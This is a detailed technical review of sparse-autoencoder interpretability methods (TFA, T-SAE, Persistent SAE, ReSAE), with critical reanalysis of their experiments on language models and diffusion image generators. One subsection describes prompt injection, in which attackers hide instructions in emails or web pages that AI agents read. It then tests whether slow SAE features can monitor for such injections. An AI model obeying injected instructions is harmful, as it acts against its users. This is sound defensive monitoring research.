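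A better test would use pairs of sentences like these and examine the activations after the sentences diverge. A probe could then check whether the predicted code at those positions encodes that "man" was a verb in one sentence and a noun in the other.

### Random walks on a grid of words

For the next test, Lubana and colleagues used a task that Core Francisco Park and colleagues described in 2025. They placed nine unrelated one-token words on a 3×3 grid, took a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words, and recorded each word they landed on. A word in the resulting text can only follow one of its neighbours on the grid.

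The model can't have learned this particular grid in training, but after enough of the text, its next-word predictions follow the grid. By then, plotting the activations along two of their principal components, the main directions in which they vary, also reveals the grid's shape. Lubana and colleagues made the same plot for each code. The predicted code showed the grid clearly, while the novel code and the SAE codes showed it only in part. For the activations, they computed three components and chose the pair that showed the grid most clearly.

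Averaging could produce the shape here too. Suppose the nine words have perpendicular vectors, so that all pairs of words are equally similar, and each position is represented by the average of the two words before it. Averaged over a long walk, the codes for a corner and an adjacent word have a similarity of 0.87, while those for opposite corners have a similarity of 0.21. Neighbours on the grid get similar codes because the walk reaches them through the same words. The grid is certainly in the model's activations, since it appears there without TFA, but we can't tell from a plot of the predicted code how much of the grid's clarity comes from the model and how much from the averaging.

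Lubana and colleagues also ran an intervention, which is a stronger test than a plot. They projected the activation of the last word onto the principal components, replaced it with the representation of a different target word on the grid, and let the model continue. A successful edit should make the model predict the target's neighbours. With the predicted code, the edit worked for four of the nine words.

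The main text also states that no other code allowed such edits. But according to a figure caption in the appendix, two of those four words responded to an edit of the novel code as well, while the SAE codes had essentially no success. The predicted and novel codes therefore differ on only two words. If the two codes were equally good, both differences would favour the predicted code one time in four.

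Even so, this is the only evidence that anything in TFA's codes affects what the model does. It would be stronger with an explanation for the five failures and a test of the same edits along the principal components of the raw activations. If those edits worked equally well, the success would reflect what the model represents about the grid, not how TFA splits the activations.

### Dialogue

For the dialogue test, Lubana and colleagues used activations from Google's chat-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, although they had trained TFA and the SAEs on the original model. They took the first 350 tokens of each of 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues, and used UMAP to plot the codes in two dimensions.

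Only the predicted code clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and arranged them in order from early to late. The other codes formed diffuse clouds. When Lubana and colleagues traced a single conversation through the plot, its tortuosity was about 2 for the predicted code, 24.8 for the raw activations, and between 25 and 30 or slightly more for the other codes. The predicted code is again much smoother than the activations it comes from.

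TFA gives orderly results on a model it wasn't trained on, which is encouraging. But most of the excerpts contain a single user message followed by the assistant's answer, so speaker and position are hard to separate. A code that only drifted slowly from the first token to the last would put most user tokens at one end and most assistant tokens at the other.

Conversations with many short turns would show whether the predicted code tracks the speaker or drifts as the text goes on. A code that tracks the speaker should return to the same region each time the user speaks again, while a drifting code would keep moving. Some excerpts have up to four turns, and Lubana and colleagues describe smooth transitions at speaker changes, but they do not score these excerpts separately. They also do not report how accurately a probe could identify the speaker from each code, which would be more informative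 than a two-dimensional plot.

### Can people interpret the novel code?

A split would be less useful if it made the features harder to understand, so Lubana and colleagues checked the novel code using the standard procedure for SAEs. For each feature, they made a browsable "feature card" showing the passages that activate it most strongly and the output words it makes more or less likely.

They show cards for features related to optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, next to cards from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma models. The novel features look about as easy to interpret as the SAE features. The examples were selected and not scored, so they show that interpretable novel features exist but not how common they are. Luo and colleagues used a stricter test for their own dictionaries, checking whether a language model can use a feature's description to predict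 where it activates.

For TFA, the cards would also need to show the predicted code at the same tokens, because a novel feature may only be cancelling part of the prediction.

Lubana and colleagues did not systematically test the effects of changing the novel features, and they leave that to future work. They add that, for the method as a whole, moving from "qualitative alignment to mechanistic claims" will require intervening on the codes while the model generates text.

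## Sparse dictionaries that sort features by how long they last

TFA uses two codes, a dense one for what can be predicted from the context and a sparse one for the rest. Two other methods, neither of which uses an attention layer, keep a single sparse code and sort its features by how long they last. In T-SAE, the researcher decides in advance how many features should last, while in the Persistent SAE a timescale for each feature is learned during training.

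### The T-SAE loss

Bhalla and colleagues start from a simple model of how people produce language. In this model, high-level variables, such as the topic and the speaker's intent, stay about the same throughout a text, while low-level variables, such as a word's grammatical gender, belong to one token. They assume that each activation encodes both kinds, and that the high-level variables are enough to reconstruct it roughly.

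Their T-SAE has about 16,000 features, of which the first 20% are high-level. Training minimizes

L = ‖x_t − x̂_high‖² + ‖x_t − x̂_all‖² + α·L_contrast,

where x̂_high is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone, x̂_all uses every feature, and α is 1. The first term makes the high-level features reconstruct as much as they can by themselves, so the low-level features learn to fit what remains. This is not a remainder in the sense used elsewhere in this report, because both groups of features read the same activation and neither predicts it from earlier ones. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a small dictionary nested inside a larger one, use the same two reconstruction terms and so make a natural baseline.

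The contrastive term works on a batch of N pairs of neighbouring tokens. Let z_i be the high-level code of one token, z′_i that of the token before it, and s the cosine similarity. Each pair contributes

−log [ exp(s(z_i, z′_i)) / Σ_j exp(s(z_i, z′_j)) ],

and the loss adds a matching term with the roles of the two tokens swapped. The term is small when a token's code is closer to its own neighbour's than to the codes in other pairs. With three pairs, perfect similarity within pairs and none between them gives 0.55. If every token had the same code, the term would be 1.10, so the high-level features can't satisfy it by never changing.

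A plain penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring codes has no such safeguard. When Bhalla and colleagues tried one on Pythia-160M, a small open model, the high-level features became less smooth, and probes on them did 7 points worse at identifying an exam question's subject and 10 points worse at identifying the question itself.

### What the high-level features capture

T-SAE reconstructs activations almost as well as Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs when all three have a budget of 20 active features per token. On Pythia-160M, it explained 94% of the variance, and the other two each explained 95%. On Gemma-2-2B, T-SAE and the Matryoshka SAE explained 75%, and the BatchTopK SAE explained 76%.

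To measure smoothness, Bhalla and colleagues took each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens and divided it by the change in the activation at that step. Lower scores mean smoother features. On Gemma-2-2B the averages were:

| | All features | High-level | Low-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka SAE | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.13 | – | – |

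The contrastive term in T-SAE mainly sorts features, putting the smoother ones in the high-level group. The dictionary as a whole is no smoother than the BatchTopK one.

This sorting doesn't always replicate. When Luo and colleagues trained their own T-SAEs, they got the same scores on Gemma for the two groups. On Pythia-160M they got 0.18 for the high-level group and 0.11 for the low-level one, whereas Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 and 0.17. Luo and colleagues weighted the two reconstruction terms 0.2 and 0.8, while the published loss weights them equally. This difference may have contributed to the reversal on Pythia-160M, although the same weights didn't cause one on Gemma.

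Bhalla and colleagues ran the probes on web text, Wikipedia and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. T-SAE codes were clearly better than the other SAE codes for identifying the subject and the question, and about as good for the part of speech. Identifying the question is close to what the loss trains for, since the contrastive term makes tokens from the same text similar and tokens from different texts dissimilar. The subject result is more informative because the probe needs two questions about European history, for example, to share features, and the loss doesn't train for that.

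The high-level features contained about as much part-of-speech information as the low-level ones, so the two groups separate meaning from grammar less cleanly than their names suggest. The separation also depends on how tokens are paired. In one variant, which paired each token with one from a random position up to about 25 tokens back, accuracy on Pythia-160M rose by 11 points for the question and fell by 10 for part of speech, with little change for the subject.

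Lasting features may also be easier to use for steering. Bhalla and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B with 30 features from each SAE, and a larger model graded the outputs for coherence and for whether they contained the intended concept. T-SAE gave a better trade-off between concept and coherence than either of two Matryoshka SAEs. When they strongly increased a feature for medical case reports, the T-SAE version still produced a case report, while the Matryoshka version produced a string of repeated digits. The comparison with one of the Matryoshka SAEs, a public one, is harder to interpret because its feature descriptions were narrower, so an output could be on topic and still fail to match.

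They also compared feature activations on the responses that people chose and rejected in an Anthropic dataset about harmlessness. Features for crime and violence were more active on rejected responses, as expected, but so were features for formal language and transition words. This led them to find a length bias in the data, with rejected responses averaging 49 tokens and chosen ones 38.

### Ordinary features already last

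Luo and colleagues object that T-SAE and TFA both build in a division that the researcher has chosen. They first asked how long features last in SAEs trained without any temporal term. For a feature with decoder direction d, they measured the projection d·x_t of the activation onto that direction. The feature's persistence at lag τ is

R(τ) = (average projection τ tokens after the feature was active − overall average) / (average projection when active − overall average).

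If the projection averages 1 overall, 5 when the feature is active, and 2 sixteen tokens later, then R(16) = (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25.

In natural documents, the median persistence was still clearly above zero after 512 tokens, the longest lag tested. In shuffled text, made by joining sentences from different documents, it fell to about zero much sooner. Fitted power laws had exponents of about 0.32 for natural text and 0.87 to 0.92 for shuffled text. With these exponents, persistence at lag 64 would be about 26% of its value at lag 1 in natural text, and 2% to 3% in shuffled text.

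This measure depends on both how long a feature lasts and which documents it occurs in. Suppose a feature for legal language has a high projection throughout contracts and a low one elsewhere, and varies at random from token to token within each contract. If it is active at one token, the document is probably a contract, so R(τ) stays positive at every lag, even though no burst of activity lasts beyond one token. Subtracting each document's average would separate the two effects.

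A second experiment tested whether past features help to reconstruct the present. Luo and colleagues kept a trained SAE fixed and added a correction based on its code τ tokens earlier:

corrected x̂_t = x̂_t + W_dec·(w ⊙ z_{t−τ}),

where w has one learned weight per feature and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. They fitted w on 200 documents and tested it on 100 others. For the BatchTopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the correction removed 0.89% of the squared error at lag 1 and 0.22% at lag 32. On Gemma-2-2B it removed about 0.40% at lag 1 and 0.02% at lag 16. With codes from shuffled text as the input, it removed nothing. Between 76% and 91% of the lag-1 weights were positive, so a feature that was active at one token usually had a little more of its direction to contribute at the next.

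The effect is consistent but tiny. The Gemma SAE left about 27% of the variance unexplained, so removing 0.40% of the error recovers about a tenth of a percentage point of the variance. The SAE already takes x_t as input, and x_t contains most of the information the past could provide, so the correction can only recover what the SAE missed. The small effect therefore doesn't show that the past predicts little about the activation.

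### One decay rate per feature

The Persistent SAE gives each feature a running state. At every token, an ordinary BatchTopK encoder computes a sparse activation a_t, and the state becomes

h_t = λ·h_{t−1} + (1 − λ)·a_t.

The decoder reconstructs x_t from h_t instead of a_t. Each feature has its own λ, which training adjusts together with the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error. The state starts at zero, and λ can't exceed 0.999. Here is a feature that activates at the first and fourth of five tokens, once with a small λ and once with a large one:

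| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation a_t | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| State, λ = 0.1 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 9.01 | 0.90 |
| State, λ = 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.73 | 1.56 |

With λ = 0.1, the state stays close to the current activation. With λ = 0.9, a single activation changes the state only slightly, but its effect fades slowly, so repeated activations add up. If a_t stayed at 10, both states would approach 10.

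Most features were fast. On Pythia-160M, the median λ was about 0.13 and the 95th percentile about 0.44, so at least 95% of features lose more than half of their state at every token. The distribution hardly depended on the starting values, and lengthening the training sequences from 32 to 512 tokens raised the median only from 0.12 to 0.15. When all features had to share one λ, it settled near 0.04, which makes the model almost an ordinary SAE.

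Luo and colleagues give examples of slow features that respond to broad subjects, such as cosmology or ethnic discrimination, and fast features that respond to strings, such as "U.S. Pat. No." or the SQL command for creating a table. Slow features activated more often than expected at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast ones at nouns. Three of the five examples from the slowest 1% on Pythia-160M have a λ below 0.39, less than the 95th percentile reported elsewhere in the paper, possibly because the examples and the distribution come from different training runs.

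Larger models had slower features. Within the Pythia family, the median λ rose from 0.125 at 160 million parameters to 0.338 at 12 billion. Luo and colleagues suggest that larger models devote more capacity to long contexts. The sparsity budget may also explain the trend, because it stayed at 20 new features per token for every model even though larger models have activations with more dimensions. Carrying old features forward gives the decoder extra entries that don't count toward the budget, which may help more when 20 new features are too few. Repeating the comparison with a budget that grows with the model would help distinguish the two explanations.

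### Subject probes and moving averages

To find out what the slow states contain, Luo and colleagues joined segments of MMLU questions on different subjects and trained a linear probe to name the subject at each token. They varied how many features the probe could use, adding the slowest first, and scored it by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. They also put moving averages on top of an ordinary SAE that they had already trained, with either one fixed λ for all features or a learned λ for each. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B, with the decoder refitted for the moving averages:

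| Code | Variance explained | AUC, 1% of features | AUC, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 73% | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Moving average, λ = 0.5 | 66% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Moving average, λ = 0.9 | 33% | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Moving average, λ = 0.99 | 12% | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Moving average, learned λ | 73% | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Persistent SAE | 73% | 0.80 | 0.83 |

The slowest 1% of the Persistent SAE's features, 164 in all, identified the subject nearly as well as the full dictionary. A random 1% of the same features scored only 0.56. So λ picks out a small group of subject features without using subject labels. Adding a learned λ to a finished SAE doesn't have the same effect.

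In the last column, which uses all features, a moving average with λ = 0.9 scored 0.91, well above the Persistent SAE's 0.83. Averaging helps because neighbouring tokens almost always share a subject, while noise that differs from token to token cancels out. Luo and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms all the moving averages, which is true for reconstruction combined with a small set of features, but not for total subject information.

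The fixed averages were also at a disadvantage in the 1% column because their features came in random order. Ranking an ordinary SAE's features by R(τ) and averaging the most persistent ones would give a fairer baseline without requiring labels.

In the Persistent SAE, too, most of the continuity comes from the averaging. In one text made of four sentences on different subjects, the cosine similarity between slow states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects. For the activations a_t of the same features, the difference was 0.03. On Gemma, the slow states scored 0.034 on the smoothness measure and their activations scored 0.263, which is rougher than an ordinary SAE. The slow features apparently activate in short bursts, perhaps at punctuation where the model has collected context, and the state persists through the tokens in between.

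### Remembering a prompt injection

Luo and colleagues also tried using the slow features to monitor for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They passed the text of recorded runs by agents based on Llama-3.3-70B through Gemma-2-2B. They trained a probe to detect the injection at the end of the untrusted text, then applied it unchanged up to 350 tokens later.

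Fast features and ordinary SAE codes detected the injection best at first, but their accuracy fell towards chance with distance from it, while the slow states kept more of the signal. Steering along the direction the probe found in the slow features also had the largest and most consistent effect on whether Gemma answered "yes" when asked about an injection. This result concerns Gemma's answers as a monitor, not the behaviour of the original agent.

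The stored state can't explain much of the retention at long distances. The slowest Gemma feature in the published examples has λ = 0.918, so only 1.4% of its state would remain after 50 tokens. Luo and colleagues propose that the same features also activate again later, because Gemma's own activations still reflect the injection. Later text may also have helped. The researchers used only failed attacks so that no malicious action would reveal the injection, but an agent that declines an instruction may mention it.

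### The comparison with TFA

Luo and colleagues trained TFA with the same dictionary size, the same number of training tokens and a novel code of 20 features. They scored the reconstructions twice, first with every entry of the code available to the decoder and then with only the entries that contributed most:

| Variance explained | Pythia-160M, TFA | Pythia-160M, Persistent | Gemma-2-2B, TFA | Gemma-2-2B, Persistent |
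|---|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 0.913 | 0.933 | 0.623 | 0.725 |
| Top 320 | 0.703 | 0.933 | 0.369 | 0.725 |
| Top 20 | 0.238 | 0.921 | 0.294 | 0.689 |

The Persistent SAE does better in every row, although with all entries it only matches an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, which scored 0.931 and 0.729. It also adds only 16,384 parameters, one λ per feature, while TFA's attention layer adds about 1.07 billion, the size of four 16,384 × 16,384 matrices. TFA may not need that many, since Lubana and colleagues got similar results with narrower attention matrices. Narrowing these four to a width of 64 would leave about 4 million parameters.

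The rows with a cap are weak evidence about the quality of TFA's split. TFA had 2,660 nonzero entries per token on Pythia and 3,678 on Gemma, compared with about 480 and 560 in the Persistent SAE's state. If 2,660 entries had perpendicular directions and contributed equally, the top 20 would account for less than 1% of the squared length. Entries in a dense code can also cancel each other, so deleting one may create an error that the full code didn't have. A cap also ignores how entries vary together. The predicted codes that Lubana and colleagues examined had low effective rank, so a few dozen numbers in a better-chosen basis might describe them well.

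The 10-point gap on Gemma with all entries is harder to dismiss. Lubana and colleagues found that TFA performed about as well as a BatchTopK SAE on the same layer of the same model. But their novel codes and SAEs had roughly ten times as many active features per token, and they trained on twice as many tokens with a learning rate about three times as high.

The smaller budget could hurt TFA more than an SAE. In the earlier example, x₃ was (5, 0), which an SAE can represent exactly with one feature. TFA first subtracts the prediction (4, 2), leaving a remainder of (1, −2), which needs two features. An imperfect prediction can thus leave a remainder that is harder to code sparsely than the original activation. This hardly matters with 200 features available, but it might with 20.

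The training setup may also have favoured the SAEs. Luo and colleagues gave them an extra loss that revives unused features, but describe TFA as training on squared error alone. They used the same learning rate for every method, and TFA was given only 256 tokens of context. Nobody has varied these settings one by one, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Together, the two comparisons suggest that TFA reconstructs as well as an SAE when the budget is large, but not when it is small.

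### Lasting features and predicted features

How long a feature lasts is a property of the feature, while its predictability also depends on the token. Slow and fast features therefore don't correspond to the predicted component and the remainder. In the earlier "Photosynthesis" example, the topic is in the remainder at the first word and in the predicted component afterwards. T-SAE would call a feature for that topic high-level at every token, and the Persistent SAE would give it the same λ throughout.

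Brief features can be predictable too, like the alternating signals in the theory section. After "U.S. Pat.", the next token is almost certain to be "No.", yet the feature for this phrase has a λ of 0.048 and counts as fast. The Persistent SAE's decay rates can't represent a regular alternation, because λ is never negative and each state depends only on the same feature's past.

T-SAE makes no prediction at all. It uses neighbouring tokens during training, but the finished encoder computes every feature from x_t alone. The Persistent SAE comes closer, because its state has two parts:

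h_t = λ·h_{t−1} (from earlier tokens) + (1 − λ)·a_t (from the current token).

Decoding the first part gives a real forecast of x_t, unlike TFA's predicted code, which depends on x_t itself.

However, the encoder reads the whole activation without first subtracting the forecast, so the second part does not measure what is new. If a topic holds steady at 5 and λ is 0.9, the state settles at 5, with 4.5 carried over and 0.5 added at each token. The activation a_t is 5 at every token, even though nothing has changed. TFA's encoder reads what remains after the subtraction, so it would have only the missing 0.5 to represent.

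The carried part made up about half of the state's total size on Pythia and 65% to 70% on Gemma. Luo and colleagues don't report how much variance it explains without the current token. Anyone with the trained models could measure this by decoding λ·h_{t−1} on new texts. The share of variance explained might be far below half, as it was for TFA's predicted code.

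## Image generators: removing the predictable part before learning features

The Persistent SAE makes a forecast but doesn't subtract it. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) subtract the forecast first and train a dictionary on what is left. Their method, ReSAE, shares only its name with the ReSAE in the introduction, which predicts one layer from an earlier layer. Theirs works on image generators, where the sequence is the stages of making a single picture. An experimenter can change the subject of the picture partway through, then check the features against the known time of the change.

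### From noise to a sequence of activations

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image in many small steps. At each step, a network uses the current image and the text prompt to estimate the noise in the image, and a formula called the sampler removes some of it. Stable Diffusion 1.5, the main model in the study, took 50 steps. The layer that Yeung and colleagues examined divides the image into an 8×8 grid and computes 1,280 numbers at each of the 64 positions. They kept the activations from about every tenth step, so each position has a sequence of six activations, x_0 to x_5, with five transitions between them.

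At each step, the network computes its activations afresh from a slightly cleaner image and the same prompt. No activation passes directly from one step to the next, and activations at neighbouring steps are similar because their inputs are. The network therefore recomputes the content that Yeung and colleagues describe as "carried forward". In a language model, by contrast, attention copies content from earlier positions.

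The similarity is strong enough to speed up image generation. In *Beyond Fixed Formulas*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) projected the final-layer activation at each of 50 steps onto those from all earlier steps. At about 90% of the steps, the remainder was less than 5% as long as the activation. Like the 80% figure for language models, this result comes from a projection, which is fitted to the activation itself, rather than from a forecast. Shen and colleagues also learned fixed weights from 50 images and used them to forecast activations, which let the image generator FLUX.1-dev skip steps. It ran about four times faster and its pictures stayed close to the originals, which is better evidence of predictability than the projection.

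### The ReSAE method

ReSAE has four steps:

1. Standardize each of the 1,280 numbers at each stage to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. For each position and each transition, fit a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights: x̂_t = W_t·x_{t−1} + b_t.
3. Keep x_0 and replace every later activation with its remainder, r_t = x_t − x̂_t.
4. Rescale the six blocks, join them into one vector of 7,680 numbers, and train a single BatchTopK SAE on these vectors.

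The main SAE has 3,840 features, of which an average of 50 are active. One code describes the whole sequence at a position, so each feature has a single activation for all stages. Its decoder direction has a block u_t for each stage t. Running these blocks through the regressions recovers the feature's course over time, φ_t = W_t·φ_{t−1} + u_t, starting from φ_0 = u_0.

On 2,500 new images, the regressions explained 67% of the variance of x_1 to x_5, compared with 57% for copying the previous activation. The regressions don't take x_t as an input, so their predictions are real forecasts, unlike TFA's predicted code for text.

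The remainders are still not innovations in the strict sense, because each regression uses only one position at one earlier stage. Adding neighbouring positions, other stages or the prompt might improve the forecast. The samplers in this study normally add no noise after the start, so the initial noise and the prompt determine the entire run. A predictor that had both and could run the model would leave no remainder.

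### A different price for each error

Yeung and colleagues prove that training on remainders is equivalent to training on raw activations with a different measure of error. For example, suppose two stages produce one number each, x_0 and x_1, both with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8. The best linear prediction of x_1 is 0.8·x_0, and the remainder has variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The SAE receives x_0 and the remainder rescaled to variance 1, which is (x_1 − 0.8·x_0)/0.6.

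Suppose its reconstruction misses x_0 by e_0 and x_1 by e_1. It then misses the remainder by e_1 − 0.8·e_0, so the two losses are

raw loss = e_0² + e_1²,
ReSAE loss = e_0² + (e_1 − 0.8·e_0)² / 0.36.

| Errors (e_0, e_1) | Raw loss | ReSAE loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.8): an error that follows the regression | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| (1, 0): an error at the first stage only | 1.00 | 2.78 |
| (0, 0.6): an error that begins at the second stage | 0.36 | 1.00 |

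With more numbers and stages, the ReSAE loss is eᵀ·M·e, where M = Lᵀ·Σ⁻²·L. The matrix L subtracts the predictions, and Σ holds the standard deviations used for rescaling. L is invertible because one can rebuild every activation by starting from x_0 and adding the predictions back. The subtraction therefore loses no information and only changes how heavily the loss weights each error.

In the example, M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of x_0 and x_1. The loss weights an error according to how the two values normally vary together, so an error of (1, 0.8) receives a small penalty because the signal often moves in that direction. The raw loss treats errors at different stages as independent. Lubana and colleagues identified an independence assumption in the prior that standard SAEs place on the codes, but ReSAE changes a different independence assumption, in the error term.

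On Stable Diffusion, changing the error measure of an ordinary SAE trained on raw sequences would not exactly reproduce ReSAE, because ReSAE uses separate regressions for each of the 64 positions. One ReSAE feature can therefore follow a different course at each position, while a feature of the ordinary SAE follows the same course at all of them.

Rescaling can also amplify noise. If a regression explained 99% of the variance, the remainder would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and rescaling that to 1 would multiply its squared errors in the loss by 100. This helps if the remainder contains the interesting change, but if it is mostly noise, the dictionary will use features to represent that noise.

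### What the new measure does to the features

The proof implies that a dictionary trained on remainders should reconstruct remainders better, and raw activations worse, than one trained on raw sequences. Its features should also concentrate at single transitions. Suppose some content of size 1 first appears in x_2, and each later regression predicts 0.8 times its previous value. In raw activations it appears as (0, 0, 1, 0.8, 0.64, 0.51), but in remainders it is (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), so a ReSAE feature can represent it with one nonzero block.

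Yeung and colleagues tested both predictions against an SAE of the same size and sparsity trained on raw sequences:

| | ReSAE | SAE on raw sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, remainders | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Variance explained, raw activations | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Features tied mainly to one transition | 64% | 4% |
| Features that peak at the last two transitions | 21% | 3% |

As expected, each SAE does better on the quantity it was trained to reconstruct. The pooled scores for remainders also include x_0, which isn't a remainder. Averaged over the five transitions alone, the scores are about 0.28 for ReSAE and 0.12 for the raw SAE. At the last transition, ReSAE scores 0.25 and the raw SAE 0.03. ReSAE's code still misses more than 70% of the variance in the remainders.

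A feature counts as tied to one transition if at least three fifths of its squared change falls there. Change is measured relative to what the regressions predict, which favours ReSAE. For example, a feature that turns on and then stays at exactly 1 changes only once by plain differences, but if the regression predicts 0.8 at every later transition, each one counts as a further change of 0.2. When Yeung and colleagues used plain differences instead, the share of features tied to one transition was 59% with ReSAE and 37% without it, compared with 64% and 4% under the original measure. ReSAE's features are still more concentrated, but much of the original gap comes from how change was measured.

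When change is measured by plain differences, 79% of the raw SAE's features change most at the first transition, compared with 45% of ReSAE's. So even where the raw features are concentrated in time, few of them can be used to detect a late change.

### Switching the prompt at a known step

To test whether the features indicate the right time, Yeung and colleagues took pairs of prompts from RIEBench, a set of image edits introduced in *One-Step is Enough* (2024). In one pair, a cat becomes a tiger. For each pair, they generated an image from the original prompt, then generated it again from the same noise but switched to the other prompt at step 9, 19, 29 or 39. The 290 pairs and four switch times gave 1,160 examples.

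For each example, they encoded both runs, subtracted one code from the other and averaged the difference over the edited object. A linear classifier then predicted the switch time from this average. It was right in 45% of cases with ReSAE's code and 31% with the raw SAE's code, compared with 25% for guessing.

The activations of the two runs are identical until the switch, so comparing them stage by stage could locate it exactly. The test measures whether a sparse code for the whole sequence keeps this information in a usable form. A linear classifier is also an imperfect way to extract this information, since it reached only 53% when given the averaged difference in the activations themselves, expressed as remainders.

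### When the size of a change gives away its timing

Switching the prompt early changes the picture far more than switching it late. In *eDiff-I*, Balaji, Nah and colleagues (2022) found that a new prompt introduced after 40% of denoising overrode the original, while one introduced in the last 7% had no visible effect. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) also finds that the prompt acts mainly in the early steps, which set the overall shape. A code could therefore reveal when the switch happened through the size of the change alone.

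Yeung and colleagues checked this by dividing each code difference by its length, which leaves only the pattern of features:

| Classifier input | ReSAE | SAE on raw sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Full code difference | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Its length alone | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| The difference after division by its length | 0.54 | 0.27 |

This control is stronger evidence for ReSAE than the original comparison. For the raw SAE, length alone is more informative about timing than all 3,840 features in a linear classifier, and little timing information remains once length is removed. ReSAE's accuracy instead rises close to the 0.60 that the activation difference reaches after the same treatment, so its timing information is in which features change.

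When the classifier can use all features, ReSAE's lead shrinks from 19 percentage points with a dictionary of 1,920 features to 2 points with 15,360, which is within the margin of error. A linear classifier with 15,360 inputs and fewer than 1,000 training examples may have had too little data. When the classifier uses only the five most informative features, ReSAE still leads by 7 points with the largest dictionary.

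### Reading the time from five features

A trained classifier can exploit any pattern that differs between switch times, even if the features don't mean what their time courses suggest. A more direct test uses the time courses themselves. Yeung and colleagues took the five features whose codes changed most, weighted each feature's profile of change by how much its code changed, and summed the weighted profiles. They dated the switch to the first transition where this sum reached half its maximum. For example, if the sums at the four possible transitions were 0.3, 0.8, 1.2 and 0.4, the estimated switch would be at the second transition, because 0.8 is the first value above 0.6, half the maximum.

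This rule was right in 60% of cases for ReSAE and 25% for the raw SAE, which assigned nearly every switch to the first transition. In a control where the new prompt was present from the start, ReSAE correctly identified the first transition for 260 of the 290 pairs. The raw SAE would also pass this control because it nearly always selects the first transition, so the result is evidence for ReSAE only when combined with its results on later switches.

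The 60% figure depends on several choices. With profiles based on plain differences, ReSAE scored 46%. Choosing the highest transition instead of the first to reach half the maximum gave 54%. The analysis Yeung and colleagues specified in advance, which used the classifier's five features and weights, gave 36%, compared with 25% for the raw SAE. ReSAE was ahead in every version, so the ordering is much better established than the 60% figure.

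### Dictionaries for single steps

Other dictionaries for image generators account for changes across time steps without subtracting a prediction. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi, 2025) trains a separate SAE for each stage it studies. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2025) uses one dictionary for all steps and gives its encoder the current step as an input. *SharedSAE* (Lei and Yao, 2026) uses one such dictionary for four parts of the network and all 50 steps.

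For the prompt-switch test, Yeung and colleagues also trained a separate dictionary on the remainders at each stage. Using all their features, these dictionaries located 63% of the switches, compared with 45% for ReSAE. Each feature belongs to one stage, so the features that changed directly indicate when the switch occurred. With five features, the two methods performed about equally well, at 42% and 40%.

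The separate dictionaries are therefore the better choice for anyone who only wants to know when something changed. ReSAE's advantage is that one feature spans the whole run. With separate dictionaries, a researcher who finds a "grass" feature at stage 2 and another at stage 4 has to work out whether they are the same.

### The same test on a diffusion transformer

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a U-Net, an older type of network. Yeung and colleagues repeated the experiment on DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates images from a class label, such as a breed of dog. They switched the label at one of three steps, so random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The regressions explained only 43% of the variance here. On new images, regressions specific to each position did slightly worse than regressions shared across positions.

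ReSAE was compared with a dictionary modelled on TIDE. In the analysis specified in advance, which used five features, ReSAE was right in 62% of cases and the other dictionary in 54%. With all features, ReSAE scored 80% and the other dictionary 51%.

The size of the change is a bigger problem in this test. A classifier given only the length of the code difference was right in 85% of cases for ReSAE and 90% for the other dictionary, higher than any of the scores above. Dividing the difference by its length eliminated ReSAE's lead with five features, but its lead with all features remained at 27 points. The result therefore transfers to a transformer for the code as a whole, but not clearly for the few features a person could inspect.

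### From timing to meaning and causes

The prompt-switch test shows that an abrupt change imposed from outside can be dated to within about ten denoising steps. It can't show that feature onsets in an ordinary run are genuine, because it subtracts one run from another, which removes anything they share, including any false onsets.

Such false onsets could occur if part of an activation is predictable, but only nonlinearly. A linear regression can't predict the squared series in the theory section, so ReSAE would count any part of an activation that behaved like it as new at every transition. *DisCa* (2026) trains a small neural network to forecast activations at skipped steps of video generation. Fitting a similar network to ReSAE's remainders and testing it on new images would show how much of the remainders a better predictor could remove.

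The meaning of the features is also uncertain. Yeung and colleagues show an early-stage feature that responds to pictures of women, a middle-stage one for lawns and driveways in front of houses, and a late-stage one for necklaces on display busts. But the necklace feature was the only one of eight late-stage candidates whose top images shared an object. Five features were almost useless for identifying the type of edit, with an AUC of 0.51 (0.5 is chance). The activation difference itself reached only 0.57, so the averaging or the classifier may account for much of this failure.

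Tinaz and colleagues tested both what features represent and how they affect the image in the closely related Stable Diffusion 1.4. They labelled features by the objects that appeared where the features were active, then strengthened those for "bee", "book" or "dog" in one quarter of the image. This moved the object to the chosen quarter in the early stages of generation, but not in the middle stages, where in one case a teacup turned into a book while the original book stayed in place. Interventions on style features did change the image's style in the middle stages. In the final stages, interventions changed only fine texture.

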